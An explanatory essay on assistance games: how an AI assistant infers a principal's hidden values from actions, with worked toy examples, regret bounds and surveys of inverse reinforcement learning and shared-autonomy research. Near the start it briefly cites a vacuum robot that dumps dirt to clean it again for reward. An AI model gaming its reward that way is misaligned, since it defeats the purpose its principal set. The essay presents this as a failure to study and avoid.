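# What an AI Assistant Must Observe About Its Principal: Actions or Underlying Values

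## An assistant that does not know what its principal wants

An AI assistant acts on behalf of its *principal*, a term from economics for the employer or client whom a hired agent ought to serve. (Many papers call the principal "the human" and the assistant "the robot", even when the robot is only software.) The assistant cannot observe its principal's preferences directly. It has to infer them from what the principal does, and perhaps also from what the principal says or how things turn out.

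Writing down an assistant's goal beforehand often fails. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. The paper instead proposes an assistant that starts out unsure what the principal wants. Its fixed objective is to serve what the principal wants, and it gets better at this as it learns. Because the objective is fixed, an assistant that watches someone in the morning may conclude that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

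Researchers disagree about what the assistant has to learn. Some build assistants that respond well to the principal's actions without estimating the values behind them. Others have the assistant infer those values or ask about them, and a few aim for help that would be useful whatever the values are. Each approach assumes that the assistant receives certain information, and a result that holds with one set of inputs can fail with another.

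### The basic terms

The principal's *latent value*, written θ (theta), determines how good each outcome is for that principal. It is latent because the assistant does not observe it. θ can be a single number or something far more complex. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. There, θ is the complete blueprint of the house, and more than 10^400 blueprints are possible. They suggest that for a coding assistant, θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) work with assistants based on large language models and write θ as a description of the user's intent in ordinary language.

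The *reward* is a number that scores what happens, based on the state of the world, the principal's and the assistant's actions, and θ. In an *assistance game*, both players receive the principal's reward, but only the principal knows θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring the reward function that would explain somebody's behaviour. Their game begins with a random draw of θ, which the principal sees. In each round, both players observe the state of the world, act, and observe each other's action. Older hidden-goal models also assume that only the principal knows the goal, but they treat the principal as part of the environment.

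A *policy* is a rule that maps what a player observes to what that player does. The *prior* is the probability of each possible θ before the assistant has observed anything, and the assistant's *belief* is that distribution updated on its observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every assistance game of their kind has a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. The assistant can therefore forget past moves once it has used them to update its belief.

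### A policy can use only its inputs

The paper's own toy example is small enough to compute by hand. A principal and an assistant make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the principal and each staple is worth 1−θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. A principal with θ = 1 has no use for staples, and one with θ = 0.5 likes both equally. The principal moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips, written as (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0) with paperclips first. The assistant moves second and is far more productive, though it loses some output when it splits its effort. It can make (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0), and then the game ends. The prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1.

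If the assistant observes nothing about the principal, it must use the same one of its three options for everybody. If it observes the principal's move, it can choose a response to each of the three possible moves, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible rules. Each of these rules is an *action-conditioned policy*. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines the assistant's policy this way, as a map from the principal's actions to the assistant's actions, while the principal's policy maps θ to actions. A *value-informed policy* would map θ itself to the assistant's action. Nobody expects to deploy one, but the best such policy shows the most that an assistant could achieve if it knew its principal's values perfectly.

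Any action-conditioned policy gives the same response to the same move, apart from deliberate randomness, so it treats two principals who make the same move alike even if their θ differs. More intelligence or computing power would not remove this limit. In the office-supplies game, θ can take infinitely many values but the principal has only three moves, so the assistant cannot distinguish between many principals with different θ.

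Extra input can never lower the best expected reward an assistant can achieve, because its policy can ignore that input. So the blind assistant does no better than the one that observes actions, which does no better than the one that knows θ. The size of these gaps varies a good deal from problem to problem.

### What an assistant might receive

The state of the world is the least controversial input, and it is sometimes enough by itself. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that in the Minecraft task, an assistant can dig a foundation knowing very little about the goal but needs specific knowledge of it to add the final decorations. In the office-supplies game, the state consists of the number of paperclips and staples plus the round number, and it gives no information about θ before the principal moves.

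The assistant also observes the principal's actions, either the latest one or the whole record. The Minecraft assistant receives the full history of states and moves, but never the blueprint.

An assistant might also observe the reward after each round. Suppose the office-supplies assistant makes 90 paperclips and learns that the reward from them was 54. It can divide 54 by 90 to find that θ is 0.6. If it had made 50 of each, the reward would have been 50 for any value of θ, so it would have learned nothing about θ. Observing the reward is very useful when θ stays fixed and the assistant knows the formula for the reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let their assistant observe the reward, but θ may change from one round to the next (the sequence is set before play begins), so a past reward may not reveal the current θ. Their assistant also doesn't need the formula. It knows its own list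 of actions, observes the principal's move, and sees the reward only for the response it tried. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistant's policy over past states and actions only, not rewards.

The assistant could also observe what its principal says. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat a user's request, an answer to a question and a correction after the fact as actions, each more probable under some intents than under others. Formally, then, saying "make me some paperclips" is the same kind of evidence as making two paperclips by hand. To interpret either one, the assistant needs some idea of who would say or do it.

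That idea is the *behaviour model*, the assistant's assumption about how likely each action is for each θ. Somebody has to supply both this model and the prior, since neither is an observation. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these two, together with the range of possible θ, the "population model". He also draws a distinction that underlies most of this subject. Unlimited data is enough for an assistant to learn how its environment works, but to learn the principal's goal it also needs an assumption about how goals produce behaviour.

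Such assumptions are hard to make when people talk in sentences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that an assistant may have no trustworthy prior over intents and no robust estimate of how probable a message is under each intent. A language model can assign a probability to any string of text, but that probability often changes with typos and length, which have no bearing on what the user meant. They instead have a language model propose a few candidate intents and then grade, in words, how well each one fits the conversation so far. These grades are a practical substitute for likelihoods, but their accuracy depends on the language model's judgement.

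The assistant also does not know θ itself. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) observe in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that if it did, the game would reduce to an ordinary planning problem in which one planner chooses both players' moves. *Regret* is the reward an assistant loses compared with some benchmark policy, so its meaning depends on the benchmark. In their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure regret against an assistant that knows θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure it against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, where the assistant still sees only actions. An assistant could therefore have zero regret on the second measure but substantial regret on the first.

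### From an action to a belief

An assistant with a prior and a behaviour model can turn an observation into a belief by Bayes' rule. For each candidate θ, multiply its prior probability by the probability that a principal with that θ would have acted as this one did. Then rescale the products so that they add up to 1:

new belief in θ = (prior of θ × probability of the action under θ) ÷ (sum of the same product over all candidates)

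After the next action the assistant repeats the step, with the new belief in the place of the prior.

The usual behaviour model is the *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q). Q is the total reward the principal can expect after taking that action, and β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the principal chooses well. At β = 0 the principal chooses at random and θ makes no difference. As β grows, the probability shifts towards better actions, and in the limit the principal takes only actions with the highest Q. Mistakes are always possible at finite β, but those that lose a lot of reward are much rarer than those that lose a little.

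Suppose, for simplicity, that θ in the office-supplies game is either 0.8 or 0.2, with even odds, and that the principal makes two paperclips. A principal with θ = 0.8 gets a reward of 1.6 for two paperclips, 1.0 for one of each and 0.4 for two staples. With β = 1, the exponentials of these rewards are about 4.95, 2.72 and 1.49, so the probability of two paperclips is 4.95 ÷ 9.16, or 0.54. For a principal with θ = 0.2, the rewards for two paperclips and two staples are swapped, so the probability is 0.16. The assistant's belief that θ = 0.8 therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.16), about 0.77. If the principal had made one of each, the belief would have stayed at 0.50, because both kinds of principal make that move equally often.

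The assistant got from 0.50 to 0.77 partly by observation and partly by assuming that β was 1. With other values, the same two paperclips lead elsewhere:

| Assumed β | Belief that θ = 0.8 | Average θ under the belief | Assistant's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 of each |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 50 of each |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 90 paperclips |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 90 paperclips |

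*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann model by assuming only that the principal's choices are good enough on average, to within some tolerance. To avoid assuming anything else, it takes the most spread-out distribution that meets this condition. β falls as the tolerance widens. This derivation is a reason to use the model when one knows very little about the principal, but a weaker reason to think people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that marketing researchers commonly use a different model of noisy choice, in which people always pick the option that seems best, but how good each option seems fluctuates at random. The paper also calls for richer models of bounded rationality.

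Someone also has to choose β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting it too high is especially harmful. This fits the bottom row of the table, where β = 5 and the assistant treats one small act as near-proof of what the principal wants. The same paper reports fairly encouraging results when the assistant estimates β from data, finding that the model then approximates many systematic human biases tolerably well.

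The Minecraft experiments give the Boltzmann model less support. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated builder by a method that approximates Boltzmann behaviour and compared it with the recorded moves of real people. Its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was about 12.2 when building alone, compared with about 1.9 for a model trained to imitate the recordings. The simulated builder was also much faster than people, finishing 79 per cent of a house in three minutes when they finished 25 per cent. The recordings came from only five people over 18 sessions, and the training method is approximate, so the result is probably stronger evidence against assuming near-optimal play in a long, intricate task than against using the Boltzmann model for a choice among three options.

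### What one action is worth

In the office-supplies game, θ can now range from 0 to 1 again. The assistant compares its options by the reward it can expect from its own turn. (The principal's two items add at most 2 and are ignored here.) That reward is linear in θ, so the assistant needs only the average θ under its belief. Ninety paperclips are worth 90 times that average, and fifty of each are always worth 50. The assistant should make paperclips if the average is above 5/9, staples if it is below 4/9, and both if it is in between.

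An assistant that observes nothing about its principal expects either item to be worth 0.5 to the principal. Making 90 of one item would be worth 45 on average, so the assistant makes 50 of each, which is worth 50.

Suppose the assistant now observes a principal who acts as if alone. Such a principal makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5 and two staples whenever it is below. (One of each is best only at exactly 0.5, which has probability zero.) If the assistant sees two paperclips, it learns that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. It then makes 90 paperclips, for an expected payoff of 90 × 0.75 = 67.5. Staples work the same way, so the overall expected payoff is also 67.5. A principal who thinks ahead to the assistant's turn has a reason to move differently for some θ, which would raise the expected payoff very slightly.

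An assistant that knows θ makes paperclips when θ is above 5/9, staples when it is below 4/9, and both when it is in between. When θ is above 5/9, its average is 7/9, so 90 paperclips are worth 70 on average. By symmetry, staples are also worth 70 on average when θ is below 4/9. These two ranges cover 8/9 of all cases, and the middle ninth yields 50, so the overall average is (8/9 × 70) + (1/9 × 50), or about 67.78.

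One move by the principal raises the assistant's payoff from 50 to 67.5. Complete knowledge of θ would add only another 0.28, so the move delivers over 98 per cent of the possible gain. Yet it only halves the interval in which θ could lie, and the assistant still can't tell a principal who finds staples worthless from one who very slightly prefers paperclips. This ignorance does little harm because the best action is the same for nearly all of those principals. The assistant chooses wrongly only when θ falls between 4/9 and 5/9, where it should have made both paperclips and staples, and even there the average loss is 2.5.

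The gain of 17.5 is what decision theorists call the *value of information*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which studies the reverse case of a person receiving advice from an AI, defines it as the improvement over having no information when the recipient uses the signal as well as possible. A recipient who misreads the signal gains less, so the assistant can achieve 67.5 only if its behaviour model is right.

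An assistant can learn more about θ and still achieve a lower average payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a principal who makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each item when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips above that. By the usual measure, this principal is more informative, because three equally likely signals carry about 1.58 bits and two carry 1 bit. After two staples, the assistant's average θ is 1/6, compared with 1/4 for the other principal. But the payoffs for the three signals are 75, 50 and 75, which average 66.7, a little less than before. For most values of θ in the middle third, making 90 of one item would have been better, but the assistant can't tell which item. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build the distinction between information and payoff into their assistant. It asks a question only when the answer should improve the eventual result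 by enough to outweigh the burden of asking, and it doesn't count reduced uncertainty about the user's intent as a benefit by itself.

The near-perfect score also depends heavily on the particular numbers in the game. If the assistant could make 70 of each item instead of 50, with nothing else changed, a blind assistant would score 70. An assistant that observes two paperclips would reach the same belief as before, with an average θ of 0.75, but it would value 90 paperclips at only 67.5, so it would also make 70 of each. An assistant that knew θ would average 74.4. The principal's action carries as much information about θ as in the original game, but observing it doesn't raise the assistant's score because it doesn't change what the assistant makes.

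## The case for responding to actions without modelling values

Suppose the principal in the office-supplies game has mixed up the two machines and makes two staples whenever they want paperclips. An assistant with a standard behaviour model would conclude that this person likes staples and make 90 more. An assistant that has learned from past rewards which response works after each move would make 90 paperclips, without needing to know why that response works.

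The main attraction of responding to actions directly is that the assistant uses no prior over θ and no behaviour model, so errors in either can't affect its response. The drawback is that it has to treat all principals who make the same move alike, although sometimes this makes its response no worse.

### When knowing the values would add nothing

Fix the way the principal acts, so that each θ leads to one particular action. The best action-conditioned policy then earns as much as the best value-informed policy exactly when, for every action the principal takes, some single response is best for all the θ that lead to that action. (Values of θ with zero probability don't count.)

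To prove this, take all the θ that lead to some action *a*, and pick any response to *a*. For each of these θ, that response does no better than the best response for that θ, which a value-informed assistant always gives. The action-conditioned assistant therefore never does better on any θ, so if it does worse on even one θ with positive probability, it does worse on average. It matches the value-informed assistant on *a* only if its response is best for every θ that leads to *a*, and it matches overall only if this holds for every action. Conversely, if the θ that lead to each action share a best response, the action-conditioned assistant can match the value-informed one by giving that response.

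The same argument gives the size of the loss, which is the shortfall at each θ averaged over the prior. In the office-supplies game, a principal with θ between 0.5 and 5/9 makes the same two paperclips as one with a higher θ, but would be better served by 50 of each item. An assistant that makes 90 paperclips instead falls short by 50 − 90θ, which averages 2.5 over this range. The average shortfall is the same for staples when θ is between 4/9 and 0.5. Together the two ranges hold 1/9 of the probability, so this assistant's expected loss relative to one that knows θ is 2.5 × 1/9, or about 0.28.

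The condition depends on how many different responses the assistant needs to give, not on how many values θ can take. There are infinitely many θ in this game but only three responses, so three moves are enough to tell the assistant which one to use. A principal who made one of each item whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9 would satisfy the condition and close the gap, losing at most 0.11 on their own turn. The condition also depends on what the assistant can do. If it can make 70 of each item, the same two moves lead it to err with probability 4/9 instead of 1/9, which is why the gap is larger, at 4.4, in that version of the game.

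The condition establishes when a good action-conditioned policy exists. The assistant still has to find that policy, which it can try to do by copying the principal or by trial and error.

### Copying a demonstrator's averages

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a learner can earn as much reward as a demonstrator without finding out what the reward function is. They assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of features that the learner knows. In their driving simulator, the features record which lane the car is in and how close the nearest car in that lane is. The learner doesn't know the weights, w, which express how much the driver cares about each feature. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

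For any way of driving, add up each feature over the whole drive, shrinking later moments by a factor γ per step, and average over the randomness of traffic. Call the resulting list of numbers μ. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total expected reward is w·μ (multiply each number by its weight and add up). Two drivers with the same μ therefore earn the same reward, whatever w happens to be. If their averages differ a little, their rewards can differ only a little:

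|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers, and ε is an upper limit on the distance between the two lists of averages. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has length at most 1.

To find a policy whose averages match the demonstrator's, the method computes the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. Once the margin falls below ε, some random mixture of the collected policies has averages within ε of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng call the method inverse reinforcement learning because it estimates weights, but the guarantee holds even if every estimate differs from the demonstrator's true weights.

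Their bound on the number of demonstrations is very conservative. With 64 features, their formula requires about 400,000 demonstrations to come within 5 per cent of the largest possible total reward with 95 per cent confidence. In their experiments on a 128-by-128 grid, also with 64 features, a handful of demonstrations was enough to approach the demonstrator's performance. A learner that repeated the demonstrator's action in each familiar square and moved at random elsewhere needed far more.

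For the driving experiment, one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. Judged by eye, the learner reproduced every style. For the nasty style, the collision average was 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the copy. The drives had no true reward, so the experiment couldn't check the reward guarantee directly.

The guarantee is that the learner does as well as the demonstrator, to within ε. A value-informed assistant might do much better than that. Matching the demonstrator is fine if I want someone to drive like me because I drive well.

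 It is less use to somebody who wants help because they drive badly.

### When the assistant has different abilities

Abbeel and Ng also assume that the learner acts in the demonstrator's environment, with the same actions available. But an assistant is often useful because its abilities differ from the demonstrator's, and matching the demonstrator's averages can then produce very bad results.

The office-supplies game shows how. Its reward is a weighted sum of two features, the number of paperclips and the number of staples, so it looks like a natural fit. Suppose the principal makes two paperclips and no staples. The assistant can make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples, and 50 of each is closest to what the principal made. If the assistant may also mix its options at random, as Abbeel and Ng's method allows, the closest average is 46 paperclips and 44 staples, which it reaches by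 making 90 paperclips slightly more than half the time and 90 staples otherwise. That mix is worth 45.5 on average to principals who made two paperclips, less than the 50 an assistant would earn if it ignored the principal altogether.

Copying the principal's proportions would work much better, since two paperclips would become 90. But deciding that proportions matter rather than totals is already an assumption about what the principal values.

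Robots face a physical version of this problem. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) explains that a robot may be unable to reproduce a person's movement because its motors have different torque limits or friction from human muscles. Some methods therefore learn to recognise and leave out demonstrations that the robot can't reproduce.

Even small differences can matter. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, compared a learner whose demonstrator shares its dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to new states) with one whose demonstrator has different dynamics. The difference in reward is at most

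γ × R ÷ (1 − γ)² × d

where R is the largest reward in a single step and d is the largest total difference between the two sets of probabilities for any state and action. They show that this bound is tight. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, shifting just 5 per cent of the probability from one outcome to another gives d = 0.1 and a bound of 9, when the largest possible total reward is 10. They also give an exact test for whether the learner can match the demonstrator's pattern of visits to states at all. Their remedy is to train a policy that holds up under the worst dynamics within some range, and it was more stable than the standard method in their experiments.

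Imitation can also fail because the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs two systems, each kept stable by its own expert, whose policy would destabilise the other system. The learner has too little data to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate the expert poorly. Any policy that imitates well destabilises one of the systems, and small errors then grow exponentially. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid this.

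### Learning a response from its results

An assistant that observes reward can learn what works with its own abilities, without having to copy anything. Reddy, Dragan and Levine built such a system to help people land a simulated spacecraft and a real quadrotor, described in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The assistant isn't told where the pilot wants to land. Earlier systems typically inferred the goal from the pilot's controls, which required a list of possible goals, a model of how pilots behave and a model of the vehicle. The 2018 system can work without any of these.

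The assistant feeds the pilot's control input and the vehicle's sensor readings into a neural network, which estimates how much reward each possible action will lead to. Part of the reward is known in advance, such as a penalty for crashing, and the rest comes from the pilot, who might press a button at the end of a flight to indicate success or failure. The assistant discards actions with low estimates and takes whichever remaining action is closest to the pilot's input. It doesn't always take the action with the highest estimate, because people steer by watching what their own inputs do, and an assistant that keeps overriding them makes those inputs worse.

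The system adapted to simulated pilots with different bad habits. In a study with 12 people playing the landing game, it substantially raised the success rate and reduced crashes. The quadrotor study had only four participants, and Reddy and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. Still, the work is good evidence that an assistant can use a hidden goal without representing it explicitly. The network may well encode something like the goal internally, but nobody had to specify the possible goals.

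### The repeated game and its benchmark

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for an assistant that learns from reward in a simpler setting, where no physical state carries over between rounds. Their game lasts T rounds, and θ has N possible values. The principal has M_H moves, the assistant has M_A responses, and the reward in each round lies between 0 and 1. The assistant sees only the reward that results from its own response. The principal knows θ, so it can work out the reward for every other combination of move and response.

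They define regret as

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward earned)

where the factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how demanding the standard is. Their main theorems use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round falls towards zero, so in the long run the players earn at least 63.2 per cent of what the best pair would have earned.

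In that best pair, the assistant still responds only to the principal's moves, which can limit the reward. For example, suppose θ is A, B or C with equal probability, the principal can send either of two signals with no loss of reward, and the assistant must name θ. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. An assistant's policy assigns one answer to each signal, so it can name at most two of the three values. In one best pair, the principal sends one signal for A, the other for B, and either for C, and the assistant answers A or B accordingly, earning 2/3 on average. Randomising doesn't help, since it only averages over policies that each earn 2/3 or less. A value-informed assistant would always name θ correctly and earn 1.

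This illustrates the matching condition. At least two of the values must share a signal, but they have different best responses. A pair that earns 2/3 has zero regret by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' definition even with α = 1, although it earns a third less than it would with a value-informed assistant. With α = 0.632, the guarantee is only about 0.42 per round, compared with 0.33 from blind guessing. Better algorithms could raise the guarantee to as much as 0.67, but exceeding that would require another signal or some other source of information.

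### One learner for each move

The assistant uses a simple algorithm that keeps a separate learner for each of the principal's moves. When the principal makes a move, the assistant gives the response selected by that move's learner, then uses the resulting reward to update only that learner. In the office-supplies game, the assistant would have three learners, each choosing among three responses, so it would never have to compare all 27 of its possible policies.

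Each learner can be an off-the-shelf algorithm, such as Fixed-Share, that handles occasional changes in which option is best. Its performance is measured by *tracking regret*, which compares the learner with a benchmark that may switch options a limited number of times. Since only one learner acts in each round, the assistant's tracking regret is at most the sum of the learners' tracking regrets. If the benchmark has p stretches between switches, this total grows roughly as the square root of T × p.

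The assistant never needs to know how many values θ could take, or what any of them mean.

### Finding a good pair of policies

If the principal acts by a fixed habit, the assistant's learners will find good responses to that habit. But the best pair of strategies may require the principal to act differently, and searching for that pair directly is infeasible in all but tiny games. With M_H moves, M_A responses and N possible values of θ, there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs, or about 10^49 for three moves, three responses and 100 values of θ.

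Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by noting that once the assistant's policy is fixed, the principal's best policy is to make, for each θ, the move that leads to the most reward. They then treat the assistant's policy as a set of move-response pairs, with at most one response per move. For a given θ, the value of the set is the reward of its best pair, because the principal will choose that one.

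This value has diminishing returns. Suppose the best pair in a set is worth 0.5. Adding a pair worth 0.8 raises the set's value by 0.3. If we first add a pair worth 0.7, adding the 0.8 pair raises the value by only 0.1. Functions with this property are called *submodular*, and efficient methods can approximately maximise them, including under a rule such as "at most one response per move" (an example of a matroid constraint).

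The method that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues adapt lets the set contain fractions of pairs, which turns the search into a smooth problem that standard algorithms can handle. It then rounds the fractions to whole pairs at random, which introduces the factor 1 − 1/e. For example, if ten pairs would each be worth 1 for some θ and the set contains a tenth of each, the smooth problem counts these fractions as a full 1. If we included each pair independently with probability 1/10, the chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. With more and smaller fractions, this chance falls towards 1 − 1/e. The method's rounding procedure follows the one-response rule and does at least this well on average.

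### Why 63 per cent is hard to beat

Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor across all such games. The proof uses the *maximum coverage* problem, which is to choose k sets from a given collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible.

This puzzle becomes an assistance game if each element is a possible θ and each set is a response, with a reward of 1 if the set contains θ and 0 otherwise. The principal has k moves, which serve only as signals. For example, an assistant might have several playlists, each suited to some moods, and the principal might have k unlabelled buttons. The assistant's policy assigns a playlist to each button, and the principal presses a button whose playlist suits their mood, if there is one. The best pair of policies therefore has an average reward equal to the share of moods that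 the best k playlists can cover. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that approximating maximum coverage by any factor better than 1 − 1/e is NP-hard, so it is also NP-hard to find a pair of policies guaranteed to achieve more than that fraction of the best possible reward.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this to learning. Suppose a fast learning algorithm had slowly growing regret for some α above 1 − 1/e. They would run it on a coverage puzzle and draw θ at random in each round. After a manageable number of rounds, the average regret would be small enough that, with reasonable probability, at least one of the pairs the algorithm had played would show whether k sets can cover everything. This would be a fast randomised solution to an NP-hard problem and would imply RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

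The result concerns the worst case as games grow large. A computer can instantly compare all 27 assistant policies in the office-supplies game, and a large game may have structure that makes it easy to solve. So 63 per cent is the most one can promise for every game, but many assistants could do better.

### How fast the players learn

The principal and the assistant also have to arrive at compatible policies without a central planner. In the paper's solution, the principal privately runs a planning algorithm that outputs a policy for each player. The principal then follows their own policy as if the assistant were already following the other. The assistant has no information about the plan and learns its policy by trial and error.

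The assistant may have to relearn its responses each time the principal changes plan, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a planner that changes its output only about √T times over T rounds, if we ignore logarithmic factors and the sizes of the action lists. The assistant's tracking regret grows as √(T × p), where p is the number of plan changes, so with p ≈ √T it grows as T^(3/4). The planner's own regret grows only as √T, so over many rounds most of the regret comes from coordination.

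The total can fall to roughly √T if the players agree on a code in advance. Whenever the plan changes, the principal makes a prearranged random sequence of moves as an alert, then uses further moves to spell out the assistant's new policy. With three possible moves, three possible responses and 10,000 rounds, the alert takes 17 rounds and the policy another three. During those 20 rounds, a principal who makes two paperclips may be sending part of a code that has nothing to do with wanting paperclips. The √T rate is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors, but whether players can achieve it without a prearranged code is an open question.

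At the rate T^(3/4), halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds, and at √T it takes four times as many. The bounds also depend on the number of actions. With ten moves and ten responses, the T^(3/4) bound is about 100 × T^(3/4), even if we drop logarithms and constants. The bound is informative only when it is smaller than T, which takes about 100 million rounds. By the same estimate, the version with a code needs about 40,000. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary, and real learners often do better than their worst-case bounds. But the theorems are better evidence that this kind of learning is possible in principle than that it can be done quickly.

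### When preferences respond to past play

All of these guarantees assume that nature fixes the sequence of θ before play begins, so preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to the players' actions. The guarantees can fail without this assumption.

In the game with values A, B and C and two signals, suppose nature now chooses θ each round after seeing the history. It knows how likely each player is to use each policy, but not the outcome of their random choices in that round. Nature can always find a value that the assistant will name correctly with probability at most 1/2. If the players succeed with probability above 1/2 on both A and B, the assistant must answer A more than half the time to one signal and B more than half the time to the other. It therefore answers C less than half the time whichever signal it receives, and nature can choose C.

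The players therefore earn at most 1/2 per round on average. In hindsight, some fixed pair would have earned at least 2/3 by ignoring whichever value came up least often. The regret with α = 1 is therefore at least 1/6 per round, however long they play.

With three values, this argument doesn't rule out the weaker standard, since 63.2 per cent of 2/3 is less than 1/2. With five values and four signals, it does rule it out, because the best pair in hindsight would earn at least 4/5, and 63.2 per cent of that is 0.506, while nature can still hold the players to 1/2.

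Nature is an adversary in this proof, whereas people don't usually choose their preferences to thwart an assistant. But people do get bored with what they have just had, and an assistant's past choices can shape what they want next. The guarantees no longer cover these ordinary cases, though the theorem doesn't show that learning fails in them.

### What the principal has to supply

The assistant does very little work in this scheme because the principal does so much. The principal has to know the reward for every combination of move, response and θ, remember past preferences, and run an optimisation with one dimension for each move-response pair. They must also stick to the resulting plan while the assistant is still learning its part. Software could do the calculations for the principal, but it would need θ as an input each round, and an assistant with access to that software would not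 need to learn from actions.

An ordinary person is more likely to act by habit. If the habit is stable, the assistant's separate learners can still find the best response to each move, and the matching condition determines how close this comes to knowing θ. The guarantee of 63.2 per cent of the best pair's reward no longer applies, because the person may never adopt the moves the best pair requires.

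The assistant also needs to see the reward after every round, and for many tasks only the principal can provide it. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) points out that deep reinforcement learning without a model of the environment needs many trials, and that asking users for feedback after each one may be taxing or infeasible. Reddy and colleagues reduce this burden by training their assistant in simulation before it meets a real pilot, which works only if somebody can simulate pilots reasonably well. Without a reward signal, an assistant can't update its learners. It couldn't discover that the principal with the mixed-up machines wants paperclips, and it would have to rely on an assumption about how people act to interpret two staples.

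## The case for inferring values from actions

An assistant that assumes something about how people act can form a belief about θ from the principal's actions. It can then use that belief in situations where it has no experience of what works.

Suppose the office-supplies assistant gets a new machine that makes 80 paperclips and 40 staples in one turn, and the principal makes two paperclips. An assistant that has learned one response per move has no past rewards for this machine, so it has to try it separately for each of the principal's moves. An assistant that infers θ can calculate the machine's value immediately. If the principal acts as if alone, two paperclips imply an average θ of 0.75. The new machine is worth 80 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.25 = 70, compared with 67.5 for making 90 paperclips, so the assistant chooses the machine without having to try it first.

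The main argument for inferring values is that what the principal did with one set of tools is evidence about what they would want from another set, including tools they have never had. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) compare the assistant to a secretary, who learns the boss's habits to help the boss, not to do the boss's job.

An assistant that infers the principal's values, θ, is still limited to choosing its behavior based on the principal's actions, but it can find a good policy with much less trial and error.

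### Helping somebody whose goal is hidden

Fern and colleagues call their framework a hidden-goal model. At the start of each episode, the principal (whom they call "the agent") picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite list. The principal and the assistant then take turns until one of them reaches the goal. The assistant sees the state of the world and every action, but not the goal.

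The model includes a fixed rule for how the principal behaves in each state under each goal. The rule may be a poor one. It doesn't depend on what the assistant believes, so this principal never acts in order to teach the assistant.

In a simpler version, the *helper-action* model, the assistant offers help with one possible action before each of the principal's moves, such as opening one of four doors or suggesting a folder. If the principal considers that action good for the goal, they take it and save one unit of effort. Otherwise they ignore the offer and take another action that suits the goal, with no extra effort. The model therefore assumes a principal competent enough to recognize every useful offer.

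The assistant can then follow a simple rule. It keeps a list of the goals that are still possible. For each action it could help with, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals that the action suits, and it offers the action with the highest total. After the principal moves, it crosses off every goal the move rules out. This is cruder than Bayes' rule because the remaining goals keep their prior probabilities.

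### Why wrong offers run out quickly

An assistant that knew the goal would never have an offer refused, so regret against that benchmark is the number of refusals. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, proved that the rule's expected regret is at most the *entropy* of the goal distribution:

sum over all goals g of p(g) × log₂(1/p(g))

where p(g) is the prior probability of goal g.

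To see why, suppose the principal refuses help with action *a* and takes action *b* instead. Let L be the total prior probability of the goals on the list before this move, A the part of L from goals that *a* suits, B the part from goals that *b* suits, and R the total prior probability of the goals still on the list afterwards.

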